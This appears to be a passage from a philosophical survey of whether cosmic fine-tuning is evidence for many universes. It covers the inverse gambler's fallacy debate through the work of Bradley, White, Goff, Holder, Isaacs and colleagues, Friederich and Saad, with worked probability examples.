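Jane and her visitor know the same thing about her partner's roll, but they learned it in different ways. Bradley (2009), in *Multiple Universes and Observation Selection Effects*, argued that the dispute depends mainly on how we get our evidence. In his view, Hacking's gambler goes wrong because he would have seen any roll that came up, and it does not matter how specific his evidence is.

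### Bradley's urn

An urn contains one ball if a fair coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. A separate fair toss determines whether each ball is big or small. A small ball comes out of the urn. Whether this is evidence that the urn contained two balls depends on whether a big ball could also have fit through the hole.

Suppose that only small balls fit through the hole, and that one will come out if there is one. The probability of seeing a small ball is then 1/2 if the urn holds one ball and 3/4 if it holds two. Seeing one therefore raises the probability of two balls from 1/2 to

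(3/4) / (3/4 + 1/2) = 0.6.

If the hole is wide enough for any ball, and one comes out at random, that ball has a 1/2 chance of being small however many balls there are. Seeing a small ball therefore leaves the probability that there are two balls at 1/2. Bradley calls the narrow hole a biased procedure and the wide hole a random one.

Hacking's gambler sees his roll by a random procedure. McGrath's Jane sees hers by a biased one, since only a double six wakes her, and her evidence can be as specific as Hacking likes. She can give the roll that woke her a name, and it is still evidence of many rolls. If it was the fiftieth, for example, it would never have happened in a game of one roll. (A note in Bradley's paper puts the chance of waking after a single roll at 1/6. It should be 1/36, but the argument is unaffected.)

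To apply this to universes, let b be the probability that any one universe has the right constants for life, and suppose that one universe and two universes are equally likely at the start. Once we learn that at least one universe permits life, the probability that there is only one becomes

b / (b + 1 − (1 − b)^2) = 1/(3 − b).

This is 1/2 if every universe is bound to permit life, and it falls towards 1/3 as life becomes rarer. With b at 1/36, M's probability is 71/107, as in the example of Alpha and Beta. White would accept the calculation, because it concerns only E', the fact that some universe permits life. To reach a similar result for Alpha, Bradley claims that Alpha is more likely to exist if there are more universes. He says that a universe is Alpha because of its properties, and that with more universes, one of them is more likely to have those properties. He finds it implausible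 that Alpha had to exist, or that it had to exist if any universe did.

Bias alone is not enough, as Leslie showed with the gambler who gets in only if the thousandth roll is a double six. Bradley mentions another exception in a note, a procedure that picks one ball at random and shows it only if it is small. Nobody could see a big ball, yet a small one is no more likely to appear if there are two balls than if there is one. Bradley ignores this procedure because he thinks it is too strange to model how we observe our universe. But it is very close to White's story of the sleepers, in which Jane gets only one roll.

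Friederich contrasts Bradley's example with one from the physicist Klaas Landsman, who imagines an unknown number of urns with one ball in each. An observer can draw from only one of them, and only if its ball is small. If she gets a ball, she learns nothing about the number of urns. Landsman's example fits our situation if we could have lived only in this universe, and Bradley's fits if we could have lived in another.

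Bradley thinks we could have existed in a different universe. Our existence may require a planet with water and a species with a certain history, or it may require the particular matter in our brains, but he sees no reason why either condition could not have held in another universe. White had pointed out that another universe might contain people exactly like us who were not us. Bradley grants this, but says it shows only that such conditions would not guarantee our existence. We can't be in two universes at once, but we might still have been in a different one, just as Jane might have woken on a different roll even if the rules allow her to wake only once.

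### When the constants drop out

Bradley also argues that M gains support even if White is right and we could have existed only in Alpha. He imagines a million people, each paired with one of a million possible rolls. If there is to be one roll, only the person paired with it goes to a laboratory, naps there and wakes if the roll is a double six. If there are to be a million rolls, everyone goes. If you find yourself awake in the laboratory, you have very strong evidence that there were a million rolls, because you were a million times more likely to go there in that case.

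All of this evidence comes from your being in the laboratory. The double six adds nothing, since your own roll had a 1/36 chance of being a double six in either case. Bradley accepts that, by the same reasoning, Alpha's existence supports M but its constants do not. White had already objected in his postscript that on such an argument any universe at all would be evidence of others. This may be a good argument for many universes, but it does not depend on fine-tuning.

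One way to make the constants relevant again is to say, as Rodney Holder did in 2002, that our universe could not have had different ones. If having the one life-permitting configuration in White's model is necessary and sufficient for being Alpha, then Alpha exists exactly when some universe permits life. White's distinction between E and E' then disappears, and both support M.

Holder argued that once White has made "Alpha" a fixed name for our universe, he cannot consistently say that Alpha might have been lifeless. Goff replies in *Is the fine-tuning evidence for a multiverse?* (2024) that we can name our universe by pointing at what is around us. Even if we name it by describing it, the description need not give its essential properties. We identify water as the colourless stuff that falls as rain, for example, but water might have been coloured and never fallen as rain. Neil Manson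 and Michael Thrush were more cautious than Holder in 2003. They objected that Hacking and White had assumed without argument that the constants are not essential to our universe, but they did not claim that the constants are essential.

Juhl's *Finetuning, many worlds, and the 'inverse gambler's fallacy'* (2005) grants that Hacking found a real fallacy but denies that arguments for many universes commit it. According to Goff, Juhl thinks M gains support whether or not a universe's constants are essential to it. If they are not, our universe is Alpha because of its haecceity, a bare "thisness" separate from all its qualities, and the more universes there are, the more likely it is that one of them has Alpha's haecceity. Graham Oppy gave a similar argument in 2006. Juhl accepts that life plays no special part in his argument. Goff points out that the same is true of Holder's version, because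 a lifeless universe with its own essential constants would have been just as good evidence of many universes.

Goff also objects that there are infinitely many possible haecceities, so the chance that Alpha exists is 1/∞ for any finite number of universes, and adding more does not raise it. Having infinitely many haecceities makes it hard to say what the probabilities are, but it doesn't follow that they are equal. If there were a million possible haecceities, a hundred universes would make Alpha a hundred times more likely to exist than one universe would. With a billion or a trillion, both chances are smaller, but the ratio between them is still a hundred.

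Goff acknowledges that fine-tuning arguments face a similar problem if the constants could have taken infinitely many values. The usual answer is to consider only a limited range of values. Leslie compares this to a bullet that hits a small group of flies on an otherwise bare stretch of wall. The hit is remarkable even if other parts of the wall are covered with flies. Goff argues that haecceities can't be restricted this way, because they have no features that could mark off a nearby range.

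### Goff's Jane and the bubble universes

People had objected to Goff that White's Jane exists before anyone rolls the dice, whereas we exist because our universe turned out as it did. In Goff's version, Jane was conceived by IVF. She learns that her doctor rolled dice and would fertilise the egg only on a double six. The doctor never did this again. Jane concludes that many other doctors must have made the same decision in the same way, which Goff says is plainly a mistake. If her own doctor might have kept rolling for the same egg, she could infer that there had been many rolls, but that would be like our universe having many attempts at its own constants.

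Goff's story closely resembles Leslie's about the boy and the frozen ova, but Goff draws the opposite conclusion, partly because he has changed a detail. A freezer with millions of ova is arguably more likely to contain the boy's than a freezer with one, but what other doctors do has no effect on whether Jane's egg existed. Goff's example shows that Jane should not infer that there were other rolls if the existence of her egg is independent of them. Bradley denies that the existence of our universe is independent of the number of universes.

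Philosophers have also disputed White's use of the total evidence requirement. Epstein offered counterexamples to the rule in 2017, and Draper defended it in 2020. Goff sides with Draper, but notes that the essentialist reply does not depend on which of them is right.

Goff mainly argues that believers in one popular multiverse theory cannot use that reply. Under eternal inflation, space as a whole never stops inflating, but some regions do, and each becomes a bubble universe. String theory adds extra dimensions, curled up in any of roughly 10^500 shapes, and the shape in a region determines its particles and forces. If random processes during inflation gave different regions different shapes, there are many universes with different constants.

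Saul Kripke held that a person could not have come from a different sperm and egg. Goff thinks a bubble universe likewise could not have come from a different region of space. Our region might have ended up with another shape, in which case our universe would have existed without life. If the constants alone determined which universe is ours, two bubbles in different places with the same physics would be the same universe, which is absurd. One could require both the right region and the right constants, but then the region and the universe it turns into would have to be two different things. Goff sees no reason to say so except to escape Hacking's charge.

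Goff seems right that a bubble's constants are contingent, but White's argument also requires that the bubble's existence not depend on how many bubbles there are. Goff's argument is therefore most effective against a slightly different inference, in which we already accept eternal inflation and ask only whether the constants vary from bubble to bubble or are the same everywhere. The number of bubbles can be the same on both theories, so our region need not be more likely to exist on one than on the other. Bradley's appeal to Alpha's existence then gives no reason to prefer varying constants.

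### The theorems of Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell

Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2022), in *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, think that no further analogy will settle the matter without a general theory of self-locating evidence, which is evidence about one's own place in the world. (By contrast, Bradley, in *Four Problems about Self-Locating Belief*, blames selection effects for the trouble in such cases, and not self-location.)

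Isaacs and colleagues first dispute White's claim that "Alpha permits life" has a probability of 1/n however many universes there are. In their example, there is either one universe, stamped "Universe One" on the outside, or two, stamped "Universe One" and "Universe Two". Nobody inside can read the stamps. Roger is in Universe One and names his universe Alpha. Alpha had a 1/n physical chance of containing life, but Roger does not know which universe he has named, so it doesn't follow that he should give the sentence "Alpha contains life" a prior probability of 1/n. Isaacs and colleagues conclude only that White was not entitled to assume that the right probability is the same for one universe as for many, and they do not say what it is.

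They then compare three rules for updating on self-locating evidence. In their example there is either one universe (probability 2/3) or four (probability 1/3). Each universe is a room in one of four colours, with at most one person in it. You find yourself in a black room. The last two columns of the table give the factor by which this observation multiplies the odds of four universes against one.

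| Rule | Weight given to each possible world | Every room has a person | Each room has a 1/10 chance of a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compartmentalized conditionalization | 1 if anyone there has your evidence, otherwise 0 | 2.73 | 3.85 |
| Self-indication | the number of people there with your evidence | 4 | 4 |
| Self-sampling | the share of people there with your evidence | 1 | 3.44 |

All three rules favour four universes when life is rare. White's complaint that fine-tuning becomes irrelevant applies only to self-indication, because it is the only rule under which the rarity of life makes no difference.

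Each rule has serious problems. Under compartmentalized conditionalization, reading almost any long book is powerful evidence of a vast multiverse, because someone is more likely to read exactly those words if there are more universes. Self-indication favours large populations whatever else we observe. Self-sampling leads to the doomsday argument. If a device has a one in a million chance of ending humanity soon, and we will otherwise spread through space for a billion years, the rule implies that we should be almost certain the device will go off, because we would be such unusually early humans if it did not.

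The theorems apply to any rule that meets four conditions. The prior probabilities must be *separable*, which means that each universe gets its features independently from the same distribution, however many universes there are. Evidence must be *local*, which means that people in exactly similar universes have the same evidence. The posterior probabilities must be *evidential*, which means that our evidence does not favour either of two possible worlds if their inhabited universes can be paired one to one so that people in paired universes have the same evidence. Finally, we must be certain that at least one observer exists.

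Let p be the chance that a universe is inhabited. Isaacs and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the evidence favours n universes over one for any n greater than 1 and less than 1/p. For example, suppose p is 1/36. The probability that exactly one universe is inhabited is 36/1296 if there is one universe and 2 × (1/36) × (35/36), or 70/1296, if there are two. Given that exactly one is inhabited, we cannot tell from our evidence whether there is also an empty one, so the ratio stays at 70 to 36 whatever else we learn. Two universes might also both be inhabited, a possibility with no counterpart if there is only one, and this can only add to the support for M. If the probability of M started at 1/2, it must therefore rise to at least 70/106, or about 0.66.

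For larger multiverses they need a further condition, *ordinariness*, which is that our evidence would not favour one universe over many if every universe were inhabited. Given this condition, our evidence supports n universes over one, for any n greater than one, by a factor of at least (1 − (1 − p)^n)/p, which approaches 1/p as n grows. They are less confident of this condition, since it can fail under self-sampling if our universe has surprisingly few people.

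A defender of White must therefore reject separability, locality or the evidential condition, even for small multiverses. White can hardly give up separability, because he built his own model on independent universes. The evidential condition is the obvious one to reject. In his model, when exactly one of two universes is inhabited, half of the time it is Beta, and he discards those cases because we would not have been there. This leaves 35 of the 70 chances in 1296. Adding the one chance that both are inhabited gives 36, the same as for a single universe, so the probability of M stays at 1/2.

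White must then say that our evidence favors a lone inhabited universe over the same universe with an empty companion, although the companion makes no difference to what anyone observes. He can defend this by saying that the description with the companion covers two possibilities, and in one of them the inhabitants are other people. (Alternatively, he could count being in Alpha as part of our evidence and reject locality.) The theorems do not rule this out, but they show that White needs more than the independence of dice. He must also assume that the probabilities depend on which universe is ours, as well as on what the universes are like.

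### Planets and universes

Friederich looks for a closer analogy than dice or urns. Earth would have been lifeless if its mass or its distance from the sun had been significantly different. Most people accept the explanation that there are a great many planets, and that we were bound to find ourselves on one of the few that suit us. Manson and Thrush thought it was clearly a bad objection that other planets do not explain why *this* planet is suitable, and asked how the same objection about this universe is any better.

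Friederich answers that we have independent evidence of other planets. Without it, someone could coherently say that Earth was just lucky and that inferring other planets from its luck would be the inverse gambler's fallacy. He says the same of our ancestors, who all survived to reproduce over the last 500 million years. We already know that they had many less fortunate siblings and cousins, so we don't need to infer this from their success. He concludes that established standards of rationality may not determine whether the inference to many universes is fallacious. Independent evidence of other universes would make the question unimportant, and some theories allow for such evidence. For example, another bubble universe could have collided with ours and left traces. But he expects such evidence to be very hard to get.

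Saad (2025), in *Planetary fine-tuning, cosmological fine-tuning, and the multiverse*, thinks that being unsure who is right is itself a reason to raise our confidence in M. In Saad's example, one coin toss decides whether there are one or two dice rollers. Another decides whether you wake only if your assigned roller gets a double six, as on White's view, or if any roller does, as on McGrath's. If you wake under White's rule, you learn nothing about the number of rollers, but under McGrath's you gain evidence for two. Since you don't know which rule applies, waking raises the probability of two rollers from 1/2 to 107/179, or about 0.6. Saad calls this non-ideal support, because a perfect reasoner would know which rule was correct. The argument also requires that there be no serious chance that fine-tuning is evidence against many universes, since that could cancel the effect.

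Saad then argues that what we know about planets strengthens the case. Earth is fine-tuned, and there are many planets. If the second fact does not help to explain the first, he says, their occurring together is a remarkable and misleading coincidence. He concludes that we have evidence that the explanation works for planets, and therefore that a similar one would work for universes. He adds that Earth turned out to belong to a large and varied collection of planets, which is some inductive evidence that our fine-tuned universe also belongs to a large and varied collection. He also points out that we would not expect so many barren planets if a designer had made the universe as suitable for life as possible.

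The induction is weak because it rests on very few cases. The argument from coincidence is open to Friederich's reply, because someone who attributes Earth's suitability to luck can still expect many planets, given what astronomers know about how planets form. Finding them shows that the conclusion was true, but doesn't show that fine-tuning was a good reason to believe it. A gambler who infers a long game from one double six may later learn that the game had been going for hours, but seeing that roll gave him no reason to think so.
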